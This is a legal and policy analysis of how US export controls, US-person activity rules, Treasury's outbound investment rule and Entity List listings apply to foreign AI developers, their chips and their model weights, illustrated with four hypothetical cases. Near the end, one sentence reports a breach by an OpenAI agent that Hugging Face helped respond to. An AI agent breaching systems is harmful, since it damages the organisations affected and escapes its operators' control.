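Training a model on illegally supplied chips generally does not make the weights illegal. The best argument that it does would rely on General Prohibition 10, which BIS has used to ban the use of chips that were made in violation of export controls. But the prohibition covers only an "item subject to the EAR". Published weights are outside the EAR, and so are most private weights trained abroad now that the 2025 weights rule is gone. The violation concerns the chips, and a company in Brazil that downloads the finished model neither uses nor services them.

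General Prohibition 10 would still apply to anyone who ran the model on the same servers knowing they were illegally supplied, because that would be a further use of those servers. Running an identical copy on lawfully acquired servers would not raise this problem.

A private fine-tune of an American model is a harder case, because the file is probably subject to the EAR. If someone sent the original weights to the data centre without a required license, the prohibition could reach the fine-tuned version. If the violation involved only the chips, BIS would have to argue that it also occurred "in connection with" the weights. That argument is a stretch, though no bolder than what BIS officials have said about parts for Ascend servers.

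Penalties for an unlawful training run therefore fall on people and companies. BIS can fine the seller or the data centre and cut them off from American goods, and it can pursue the developer for causing or aiding the violation. A court might in theory order a convicted developer to forfeit what it gained from the crime, perhaps including its rights in the model, but copies on other people's computers would keep working.

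In Case B, the Chinese company rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and whether the training run was legal depends on dates and size. If the data centre received the chips and the company finished training before 19 November 2026, the rental was probably lawful, unless the operator had bought the chips specifically for this customer or was headquartered in China. If the rental was already under way above the threshold on that date, the operator must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 or risk its future supply of chips. If the operator assigned existing chips to the company after the rule took effect, it needed a license for any amount above 12,000,000 TPP. New chips shipped to Malaysia for the run need a license at any size, unless the data centre belongs to an American company and the total stays below the threshold. The published weights stay outside the EAR in all of these situations.

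In Case C, the November rule adds almost nothing. The company trained in China, where advanced chips subject to the EAR already required a license. Under the Ascend guidance, BIS would presume that the company's use of Huawei's chips broke the rules, but it has no practical way to stop a training run in China on chips already there. The guidance does not cover the models that such a run produces. A Brazilian bank can run the published weights on its own Nvidia servers, but if it installed Ascend servers to run the same file, BIS would presume a violation.

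## Restricting what Americans may do for foreign developers

A private French model and a public Chinese one can both be outside the EAR, but an American engineer who works on either must still follow the US controls on US persons. These controls depend on who does the work, so they can apply even if the model, code and chips have no American connection. At present, they cover only a short list of dangerous purposes, which does not include commercial AI.

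An American company's foreign branches count as US persons too. A subsidiary it incorporates in Ireland does not, but the Americans who work for it do.

### The list in the statute

In ECRA, Congress required the President to control what US persons do, "wherever located", in relation to specific nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for making the ingredients of chemical weapons, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and "foreign military, security, or intelligence services" (50 U.S.C. 4812(a)(2), *Authority of the President*).

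The last entry originally covered only foreign "military intelligence services". In December 2022 Congress inserted "security, or" before "intelligence", so the entry now covers military, security and intelligence services, including ordinary army units and civilian spy agencies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has used little of this added power. Its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed to restrict American support for military production, intelligence agencies and a defined class of military end users. As of August 2026, the regulation still did not include these changes.

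Section 4813(d) of the same title goes further for the weapons and nuclear entries. It requires Americans to get a license for activities that "may support" the design, production or use of such items, even when the items are uncontrolled. The subsection does not mention military or intelligence services, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security added military intelligence to its regulation in January 2021, it cited the list and a general clause that lets the Commerce Department take other necessary action, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021).

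### What counts as support

As of August 2026, section 744.6 of the EAR (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*) requires a US person to get a license to "support" work on nuclear devices or missiles in certain countries, chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or military intelligence in China, Russia and the other countries covered by section 744.22.

Support includes sending an item that is not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, or arranging the shipment, knowing that the item will serve one of these purposes. The broadest part of the definition is "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the end use or user. Examples include storing, servicing and financing.

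Help can meet the "may assist or benefit" standard even if it is minor or unsuccessful. The main limit is the word "know", which, as elsewhere in the EAR, includes awareness of a high probability. An engineer who is nearly sure that her customer is a Chinese military reconnaissance unit therefore can't avoid the rule just because she has never seen written confirmation.

These prohibitions apply even when a model's weights are published. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but an American who teaches Chinese missile designers to use it could still need a license, because the regulation restricts the teaching. BIS must refuse a license if the support would materially contribute to a weapon on the list. It reviews applications to support military intelligence with a presumption of denial.

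### The chipmaking precedent

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied its control on US persons to an ordinary commercial industry. Its new rule restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The rule also required US persons to get a license to ship or service uncontrolled items for Chinese factories making advanced chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) later revised the rule.

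BIS reasoned that such work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, since advanced chips go into the supercomputers that weapons designers use. An American who repaired a Dutch machine at a Chinese factory therefore needed a license because of the kind of chip the factory made, even if she knew of no weapon involved.

The industry reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Two American toolmakers, Lam Research and KLA, pulled staff out of the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, reportedly told its American engineers to stop working on product development. Some people eventually changed nationality instead. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's 2024 annual report listed him as Chinese.

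In October 2023 BIS exempted from the rule individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally, unless a Chinese-headquartered company owns a majority of the employer. The rule therefore no longer stops an American at ASML from servicing machines in China, though Dutch law and the controls on American parts still apply. The rule also does not cover clerical work, published information or fundamental research. None of these exclusions applies to the older prohibitions on supporting weapons and military intelligence.

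### The 2025 guidance on training

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first connected the control to AI training on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists three activities that might need a license. Two involve supplying or reassigning chips to train models for customers headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The third is a US person providing "any 'support'", or performing any service or employment, that may assist such training.

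An introductory sentence limits all three items to cases where there is knowledge that the model "will be used for" weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The last item therefore applies only if an American knows both that the training is for a Chinese party and that the model will have one of these uses. Without that limit, it would cover nearly every American who works for a Chinese AI company.

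Lawyers worried about how BIS would prove the second kind of knowledge. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* treats training for a Chinese customer as a red flag, which requires further checks, and warns that ignoring it could be enough for BIS to bring a case. *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement*, from the law firm Hughes Hubbard, reads "for or on behalf of" as covering indirect work too. This cautious advice is sensible for a cloud company with many customers, but a red flag does not itself create a license requirement. A provider that investigates and finds that the customer is only training a shopping assistant may continue.

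The statement's definition of training covers fine-tuning but not running a finished model. Running one for a reconnaissance unit would still be support under section 744.6.

The statement is probably still in effect. No withdrawal is publicly known, and BIS's summary of its November 2026 rule mentions neither the statement nor controls on US persons. Withdrawing the statement would change little, because it explains a regulation that would remain in force. The November rule has made the statement's first two items mostly redundant for large foreign data centres, whose suppliers and operators now need a license even without evidence of a weapons or intelligence purpose.

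### Engineers, hosts and volunteers

An American engineer in Hangzhou who improves a chatbot that a Chinese laboratory sells to banks and schools needs no license from BIS. If her manager assigns her to adapt the model to sort satellite images for a military reconnaissance unit, she needs one and will almost certainly not get it. A contract with an army hospital or supply depot would not trigger the rule, because neither is an intelligence organisation, but the 2024 proposal could have extended the rule to such contracts.

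The engineer's obligation is less clear if she reads in a newspaper that a reconnaissance unit has started using the ordinary public version. She now knows that her work on the next version "may assist" that unit, so the regulation, taken literally, might require her to stop. The better reading is that she must know of a connection between her own work and the military user, such as a contract, a request or a feature built for it. Otherwise one such user could make every improvement to a general product unlawful. BIS has not said which reading it accepts, so a careful engineer would ask for an advisory opinion.

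The same prohibitions apply to an American at a French laboratory, because the exclusion for employees of allied companies covers only chipmaking. But French military intelligence is not on the regulation's list, so even a contract with it would not trigger section 744.6, though State Department rules on military assistance might apply. The American would need a license if she knew the laboratory was adapting its model for a Russian military-intelligence unit or for anyone's chemical weapon.

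For an American cloud company, section 744.6 matters most when the chips are in the United States. Renting chips in Virginia to a Chinese laboratory is outside the November 2026 rule, and under BIS's 2009 opinion the rental is also outside the EAR's controls on items. Section 744.6 can still apply, because renting out computers is a service. The company needs a license if it knows that the training may help a listed weapons programme or a military-intelligence user. If it knows only that the customer is Chinese, it has to investigate further but need not refuse the work.

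The operator of a US website that offers foreign weights for download is in a safer position, because it may have millions of anonymous users and no idea what they do with the files. But if a Chinese military reconnaissance unit opened a paid account under its own name, the operator would know whom it was serving. It couldn't defend itself by saying the weights were public, because the regulation lists storage as an example of support. Proposals to make American hosts of Chinese models liable in other ways would add duties that this rule doesn't impose.

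Contributing code to an open project without pay can also be a "service", because the regulation does not mention pay. An American volunteer who fixes a bug in a public training program, knowing only that Chinese laboratories use it, has no knowledge of a prohibited end use. He would have that knowledge if a developer from a Chinese missile institute asked him to make the program work with the institute's guidance data and he agreed.

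The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). It upheld a ban on providing services to foreign terrorist groups, even when the service was teaching and advice, but read the ban as covering work coordinated with the group and not independent advocacy. A court would probably treat the Ohio volunteer's public bug fix as independent and his work for the institute as coordinated. If BIS tried to punish him for the bug fix alone, he would also have a good First Amendment defence, since source code is much closer to protected speech than weights are.

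### Whether BIS could control ordinary training

None of these examples makes help with an ordinary commercial model unlawful. To require a license for it without a new statute, BIS would have to establish three things:

1. Training a general-purpose model may support one of the purposes in ECRA.
2. BIS may act on that possibility for a whole class of models, without evidence about each developer's customers.
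3. BIS has given US persons notice that they need a license.

The first is plausible for the most capable models. In its 2025 statement the Bureau of Industry and Security determined that access to advanced chips for training has "the potential to enable" military-intelligence and weapons uses, and the government's case against Anthropic's models in June 2026 rested on similar fears. But "may support" must have some limit, because even electricity and accounting software may support a missile programme. A model that can help design a missile is much closer to the statute's purpose than one that recommends products to shoppers.

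The second has a precedent in the 2022 chip rule. The regulation lets BIS give notice when an activity "could involve" prohibited support, but the wording in section 4813(e) is "involves", so a challenger could argue that the regulation goes further than the statute. BIS could reply that nobody can know in advance which chip or model will end up in a weapons laboratory. No court appears to have tested the chip rule, and ECRA's limits on judicial review make a challenge difficult. The clause that allows other necessary action does not help BIS much, because it covers only what is needed to carry out the statute and can't add commercial AI to the list.

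The third fails today. BIS has to give notice individually, by amending the EAR, or by publishing a separate notice in the Federal Register. It has published no general notice for AI training, and the 2025 statement keeps the condition about weapons and military intelligence. Americans may therefore help a Chinese company with ordinary commercial training without a license from BIS.

That could change quickly. BIS could probably write a rule for very large training runs modeled on the chip rule, though the link to weapons would be weaker. It could also inform a single American cloud company that serving a named laboratory requires a license. An official may give this notice orally and follow it with a letter within two working days. Such a notice would avoid the main difficulty in the Anthropic order because BIS would not have to show that remote use is an export, but BIS would still have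 to tie the laboratory to a purpose in section 744.6.

### What Congress has considered

The Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act, or ENFORCE Act, would have removed the need for such an argument. A bipartisan group introduced it in the House in 2024. A committee approved it, but it expired in January 2025 without a vote by the full House.

According to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, the bill's two main parts would have let BIS require licenses to export AI systems that endanger national security and control what US persons do with those systems. As an example of the second power, the think tank describes requiring American laboratories to carry out security checks before collaborating with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. Such a requirement would have covered much more than section 744.6 does, because a laboratory can have military links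 without doing any work for military intelligence.

The bill defined covered systems loosely, including those that "could foreseeably be modified to exhibit" dangerous capabilities. American Action Forum objects that this might cover face recognition for airports and shops, since armies use the same technology, and that licensing by several agencies could slow early research. Both objections are reasonable given the bill's wording, but BIS would have had to write rules under it and could have set a narrower threshold.

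Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban in January 2025, which has not become law. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have barred Americans from AI research and development in China or with many Chinese institutions, even if the work had no military purpose. The Remote Access Security Act would not change the list of controlled activities, so it would not restrict an American who helps train a Chinese model on Huawei's chips.

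### Aiding and abetting

ECRA also forbids anyone, American or foreign, to aid or abet a violation of the export rules, and a wilful offender can face up to 20 years in prison. Section 744.6 differs because an American can violate it even if the foreign developer has done nothing wrong.

The January 2025 rule warned cloud providers in a new red flag, number 28, according to the text archived by AGORA. The red flag applied when a provider helped train a model above the weights threshold for a company headquartered outside the United States and its 18 partners. Because weights are digital and easy to move, BIS saw a "substantial risk" that the customer would export them without a license and that the provider would have "aided and abetted" the violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for any necessary license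 or tell the customer to do so before the export.

BIS was using cloud companies to check exports of weights that the companies did not own. This made some practical sense, since a provider can see a training run of 10²⁶ operations on its own machines and BIS cannot. But with 4E091 gone, a customer that copies ordinary private weights from a Malaysian data centre to Beijing generally commits no violation, so its provider can't be guilty of aiding one. Liability remains possible where the weights are still subject to the EAR and need a license, or where the provider helps a customer obtain chips unlawfully.

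### Objections about talent and open work

Critics of a broader control on US persons, citing what happened in chipmaking, argue that if Americans cannot work for foreign developers, some will give up their citizenship or green cards, and foreign companies will hesitate to hire anyone who might become a liability. The 2023 exclusion for allied employers addresses this concern well for someone at a laboratory in Paris, but it doesn't help a Chinese-born engineer with a green card who has an offer in Shanghai. A government that wants such engineers to stay in California may not want to make permanent residence a burden.

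A ban would probably also hurt Chinese AI laboratories less than it hurt chipmakers. Chip factories depend on complicated machines from a few companies, whose engineers keep them running, while model developers learn largely from papers, public code and their own experiments. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. A few people with experience of the largest American training runs may matter more than their number suggests, but they usually have confidentiality agreements, and sharing their employers' unpublished technology may already be an export.

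American Action Forum argues that the export part of the ENFORCE Act would require universities to get many licenses to let international students use controlled models and chips. It cites 2021 figures in which 83 percent of the doctorates earned by international students were in science and engineering. The January 2025 weights rule had partly addressed the same concern for companies. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes that the rule exempted foreign employees of firms headquartered in the United States or a partner country from deemed-export licensing. A control on activities could require the students themselves to get licenses, because they are US persons while they are in the country. For example, a student in Boston who worked remotely for a laboratory in Beijing could need one.

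Covering open-source work and exempting it would both have serious drawbacks. A maintainer who accepts a code change cannot know everyone who will benefit from it, and a broad rule might lead American companies to stop publishing tools that American researchers also use. BIS could exempt published code, as it did for chipmaking. That would protect the maintainer, but Chinese developers would keep access to most of what they now learn from Americans. A rule limited to knowing support would do little about published models. Reuters reported that Chinese institutions linked to the military had built an intelligence tool on Meta's published Llama model. They needed no contact with Meta to do this, so such a rule would not have stopped them.

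### Americans in the four cases

Americans may work on the private French model in Case A without a license from BIS. An American cloud company may also supply the computing power. They would need a license only if they knew of a purpose covered by section 744.6, such as building a version for Russian military intelligence.

In Case B, American engineers may help the Chinese company train a model in Malaysia, as long as they don't know of any weapons or military-intelligence use. If the data-centre operator is an American company, the same condition applies to its services. The operator's duty to get a license for the chips is separate.

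The Chinese company in Case C trains on Huawei's Ascend chips, which creates a further risk for American staff. Section 744.6 does not forbid ordinary commercial work there either. But if BIS is right that the chips result from export violations, an engineer who runs training jobs on them may be using unlawful items under General Prohibition 10. Designing the model on paper or cleaning its training data would be safer.

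In Case D, Americans may fine-tune the closed model for the Emirati company, because ordinary work for a company in Abu Dhabi is not support for any listed purpose. The weights are probably still subject to the EAR, so aiding and abetting is a more realistic danger than in the other cases. An American employee may prepare the file for the Saudi hospital if that transfer needs no license. If she knowingly helps send it to a company on the Entity List without a license, she could be liable along with her employer.

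## Restricting American investment in foreign developers

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, chips or quantum technology. It took effect on 2 January 2025 and applies even if nothing involved is subject to the EAR. The rule could bar an American fund from buying shares in a Hangzhou company even if an American engineer needs no license to work on an ordinary commercial model there.

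The executive order behind the rule addresses the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment, as well as the money itself. For example, a well-known Californian fund can help a young company hire engineers and find customers.

### Who and what the rule covers

The rule binds US persons, defined much as in the EAR. The only country of concern so far is China, including Hong Kong and Macau. A company counts as Chinese if it is headquartered, incorporated or has its main place of business there. A company anywhere else also counts if Chinese persons together hold at least half of its voting interest, its board's voting power or its equity. A Singapore laboratory that is 60 percent owned by Chinese citizens is therefore covered, unless excluding the stakes of those who are US permanent residents brings the Chinese share below half.

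The rule can cover a European company with few Chinese shareholders. Treasury treats an investment in such a company like one in a Chinese AI developer if the company has a stake in the developer and more than half of the company's revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses is attributable to the developer.

Covered deals include buying shares or debt that converts into shares, lending on terms that give the lender a share of profits or a board seat, forming a joint venture with a Chinese partner anywhere in the world, and setting up a new AI business in China. The restrictions do not cover ordinary bank loans, paying to use a model, or downloading its weights.

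The largest of several exceptions covers publicly traded shares, as long as the buyer gets no more than the usual rights of a minority shareholder. Another lets employees accept shares or options as pay, even from a company that other Americans may not invest in.

Treasury expects investors to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", so they can't avoid the restrictions by not asking questions. It also treats evasive answers from the target company as a warning sign.

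### Banned and notifiable deals

An investor must report a notifiable deal within 30 days after completion. The investor doesn't need permission and may hear nothing back except an acknowledgment. A banned deal may go ahead only if Treasury grants an exemption in the national interest.

For AI, the difference depends partly on how much computation the Chinese company used to train its system:

- above 10²³ operations, the investor must notify Treasury;
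- above 10²⁴ operations, the deal is banned if the training used mainly biological sequence data, such as genomes;
- above 10²⁵ operations, the deal is banned whatever the data.

The lowest threshold covers quite small models. By the usual estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters passes it after about 2.1 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took roughly

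6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

V3's training compute was 33 times the threshold for notification but only a third of the threshold for a ban. If V3 had been DeepSeek's largest model and the company met none of the rule's other tests, an American could have bought a stake in the company and told Treasury afterwards. Even so, the investment ban starts at a tenth of the threshold for the 2025 control on weights.

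The other tests concern use and apply to models of any size. A deal is banned if the company develops an AI system exclusively for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intends it for such a use. If the system's design allows for one of these uses among others but the company does not intend it for that use, the deal is notifiable. The distinction is narrow, and the investor has to judge it from the company's contracts and marketing. Deals involving systems intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) or controlling robots are also notifiable.

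If a Chinese company is on the Entity List or one of several other government lists, the rules ban Americans from making investments in it that they would otherwise only have to report.

The rule is more lenient towards companies that build on someone else's model, which count as developers only if they design or substantively modify the model itself. A Chinese bank doesn't become an AI developer just by fine-tuning a published model for its own staff, unless the internal use is one of a few sensitive ones, such as surveillance.

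### Funds and executives abroad

An American company must take "all reasonable steps" to stop a foreign entity it controls from making a banned investment, and must report any notifiable investment the entity makes. It therefore can't avoid the rule by investing through a subsidiary in Ireland. Control means holding more than half of the entity's votes or its board's voting power, or acting as a fund's general partner or investment adviser. The rule therefore covers a Cayman fund with an American adviser, even if all the fund's money comes from Kuwait.

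Treasury counts indirect holdings through a chain of companies. If an American company owns 60 percent of an Irish firm that owns 51 percent of a Singapore fund, Treasury attributes the whole 51 percent to the American company, which therefore controls the fund. If the American company owned only half of the Irish firm, Treasury would count its share in proportion. Even if the Irish firm owned 80 percent of the fund, the American share would be 0.5 × 80 = 40 percent, which is not control.

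The rule also applies to individuals. An American partner at a London fund may not direct, decide on or approve a deal that an American would be banned from making. The fund itself may still go ahead if she recuses herself by staying out of the negotiations, the documents and the vote, and making no recommendation. The result is odd because the Chinese developer still gets the same money, although it does not get her advice on the deal.

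### Manus and the first penalty

The best-known inquiry concerned Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent. In spring 2025, the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, and Semafor reported in May that Treasury was examining the deal. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says Treasury struggled to justify its review after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore. No penalty or formal finding is publicly known.

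Moving to Singapore did not by itself take Manus outside the rule, because it would still have counted as Chinese if Chinese citizens and companies held half of it, or if its managers still ran it mainly from China. It was also unclear whether Manus developed AI as the rule defines it. Its agent ran on an unmodified version of Anthropic's Claude, but one of its founders said it also used fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. It is debatable whether that fine-tuning was "substantive modification". Benchmark had a reasonable defence on both points, so the inquiry is stronger evidence that the rule has gaps than that it is effective.

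Treasury's first penalty involved a much smaller investment. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, an American company, put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai developer of AI for robots. Amidi did not report the investment, and Treasury fined the company $200,000, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Treasury imposed the fine in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

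The fine was more than twice the investment, which was possible because the civil maximum is the greater of twice the deal's value and $250,000 before inflation adjustments. According to a Taiwanese news report, 方 (2026), *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰*, Treasury found the deal through routine monitoring and did not accuse Noematrix of anything. The case shows that Treasury can find a small investment by a foreign subsidiary. But Noematrix kept the money, and Amidi could have invested lawfully by filing a form.

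For deliberate violations the maximum is 20 years in prison, and Treasury can force an investor to undo a banned deal.

### The December 2025 law and Treasury's proposal

The original program rested on an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. On 18 December 2025 the annual defense act gave it a statutory basis, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains that this changed nothing immediately, because the new law works through regulations that Treasury still had to write. Pillsbury's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions* notes that Treasury had 450 days to do so, which gives a deadline of 13 March 2027.

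The COINS Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern. It also covers Venezuela while the Maduro regime lasts, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), though Treasury has left Venezuela off its proposed list. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies. It also lets investors ask Treasury in confidence whether a planned deal is banned, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

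Treasury published its draft rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. It had received only about 100 notifications in 21 months. The law firm Wiley explains in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) that the draft would not apply to past deals and that the 2025 rule stays in force until Treasury finishes the new one.

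The draft is much stricter on AI than the present rule. It would ban investment in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments in China* (2026). It would also drop the thresholds of 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. Rhodium Group explains this change as a concession that the technology moves too fast for one benchmark to identify the advanced models. The proposed definition includes anything that runs on a model, including drones and self-driving cars, so an investor in a Chinese carmaker or warehouse-robot company would face the same ban as an investor in DeepSeek.

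Banning every AI deal solves the problem of thresholds that go out of date, but only by giving up the attempt to say which AI is dangerous. It would also end the notifications required under the present rule, from which Treasury learns which smaller developers Americans are backing and on what terms.

Accounts of the draft rule differ on small investments. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (Radar Digital, 2026) says the $50,000 exception covers only the duty to notify. On that reading, an American who put $20,000 into a friend's AI start-up in Shenzhen would still face the full ban.

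Two of the proposed changes would help the rules cover future companies like Manus. A company's principal place of business would include the place where it does most of its work, and a company would count as Chinese if a Chinese person could direct its management by contract, even without owning half of it. A start-up with a legal address in Singapore and its engineers in Beijing would probably be covered.

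### Making foreign data centres follow the rule

These restrictions bind Americans and what they control, but in January 2025 BIS tried to extend them to foreigners by offering easier access to advanced chips. U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) let data-centre operators apply for trusted status, which allowed them to receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. One condition was that the operator follow part 850 "as applied to U.S. persons", even if it was not a U.S. person. The condition also covered the operator's parent companies, subsidiaries and staff acting in their professional roles.

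An Indian operator with trusted status, for example, could not have bought a stake in a Chinese laboratory that trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. It would have had to report its smaller Chinese AI investments to BIS instead of Treasury. BIS also barred operators from using an exception that lets Treasury relax the rule for countries with their own screening, so an operator from such a country would still have had to follow the American rule. Operators also had to report their joint ventures with Chinese companies and most Chinese stakes in themselves.

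The penalty for breaking the condition would have been losing trusted status, which could matter far more to a data centre than a $200,000 fine. But the condition affected only companies that wanted the status, so a Gulf investment fund that owned no data centres could have ignored it. BIS removed the condition in November 2026.

BIS could put similar terms into individual agreements. The two Emirati companies that have to become US companies may become subject to the investment rule more simply, as US persons.

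### What a financing rule can do to weights

Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants to raise $1 billion. If American funds can bid, investors might value it at $20 billion including the new money, so the founders would sell 5 percent of the company. Without American bidders, the valuation might be $16 billion, and the founders would have to sell 6.25 percent. The laboratory would still raise $1 billion and could spend it on the same training run.

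The rule requires no license to train, release or download a model, and it treats developers who publish their weights the same as those who keep them private. It also incorporates the emergency-powers statute's limit on regulating trade in informational materials, even indirectly. Its effect on weights therefore depends on whether the developer needs American money it can't replace.

The main Chinese developers mostly don't seem to depend on American investment. DeepSeek trained V3 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, so there was no American investor to restrict. Moonshot raised much of its early money from Chinese companies, with Alibaba leading a round of about $1 billion in 2024. Because of the exception for traded shares, Americans may still buy Alibaba's shares in New York, and Alibaba may spend its money on its own Qwen models or on a stake in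 Moonshot. However, buying existing shares from another investor gives Alibaba no new cash.

BIS put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, which made American private investment in it illegal almost regardless of the size of its models. The company raised money from Chinese local governments and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Chinese developer MiniMax listed there the same week, and each company raised more than $500 million. Americans may generally trade both companies' shares under the exception for publicly traded securities. McDermott's *OISP’s publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act* describes five Treasury answers from December 2025 on the exception's limits.

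Investors from other countries can also replace American ones. A fund belonging to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, reportedly joined an investment in Z.ai in 2024.

The best argument for the rule is that early investors bring advice and connections as well as money. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". That is plausible for a start-up with ten employees and no reputation, but much less so for Moonshot or DeepSeek, which can already attract staff and investors with their models. The rule may do more to prevent future competitors from emerging than to slow the developers whose weights people download today.

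### European and British screening

The European Union has no equivalent ban. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments outside the EU in AI, chips and quantum technology, going back to 2021, and report by June 2026. Like the American notifications, these reviews collect information, but they aren't mandatory and don't single out China. National governments still decide whether to block a deal.

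The United Kingdom uses a general law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers examine some outward deals case by case. It restricts ordinary venture capital less than the American rule does, because it mainly covers acquisitions of control or influence and requires a British connection. A London fund could usually buy 5 percent of a Chinese laboratory without raising concerns under the Act.

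The British law covers more transfers of technology than Part 850 does, because it applies to acquisitions of assets, including "ideas, information or techniques", as well as companies. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. They could plausibly do the same if a British developer proposed to transfer private weights to a Chinese joint venture. Part 850 would also cover such a joint venture by an American developer, but not a sale of the weights alone, which falls under the EAR.

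Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to align their investment screening. Washington has reason to do so, because when an American fund leaves a deal, a European or Gulf fund can take its place.

### Investing in the four cases

Americans may invest in the French company in Case A. It trained a model with 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, far above the threshold for a ban, but France is not a country of concern. This would change if Chinese investors acquired half of the company, or if a Chinese AI subsidiary came to account for most of its revenue or spending.

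The developer in Case B is Chinese, so the investment rule applies even though it trained in Malaysia. An American fund must notify Treasury of an investment in the company if any of its models took more than 10²³ operations to train, and may not invest if any took more than 10²⁵. Publishing the weights changes neither requirement. The fund may invest in the Malaysian data centre company if that company is not Chinese under the ownership tests. A joint venture with a Chinese partner to install the machines would be riskier, because the investment rule also bans deals involving supercomputers large enough to fall under the EAR's supercomputer rule.

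The same thresholds apply in Case C, and the use of Huawei's chips does not affect them. If Treasury adopts its draft, private American investment in the developers in both cases will be illegal no matter how much computation they use. The developers could still release their next models, and Americans could still download them.

In Case D, Americans may invest in the Emirati company as long as it isn't Chinese under the ownership tests. The company may also buy a stake in a Chinese laboratory, unless Americans control the company. If its chief investment officer is American, she must stay out of any deal that the rule would forbid her to make herself.

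## Blacklisting or sanctioning a foreign developer

The investment rule bars Americans from buying shares in some Chinese laboratories but still lets them sell those laboratories laptops and office software. An Entity List designation would stop most of those sales, but it would not stop anyone from downloading the laboratory's models. Treasury sanctions would restrict dealings in both directions, though even these may not cover a published file. As of early December 2026, neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot was publicly known to have been listed or sanctioned.

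### What a listing restricts

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). To list a company, it needs only specific facts that give reasonable cause to believe the company threatens American security or foreign policy. In late November 2026 BIS listed the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and six other firms, citing a "significant risk" of diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not state in the rule that a diversion had occurred. The committee could list an AI developer on similarly thin evidence.

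BIS generally presumes that it will refuse licenses to supply a listed company. Chinese developers already need a license for the most advanced chips, so listing one would mainly affect its access to ordinary items such as servers, private software and unpublished technical advice.

A listing restricts only exports to the listed company. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", which may describe the commercial pressure but not the rule. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is already on the list. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 the American model repository Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 to help respond to a breach by an OpenAI agent. Hugging Face needed no BIS license to run published weights.

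Using a listed developer's own online service is riskier. If an American engineer pastes an unpublished pump design into Moonshot's chatbot, she sends technology to a company in China. Sending an EAR99 design there normally requires no license, but it would require one if Moonshot were listed. She could avoid the problem by running Moonshot's Kimi K3 model on her own server.

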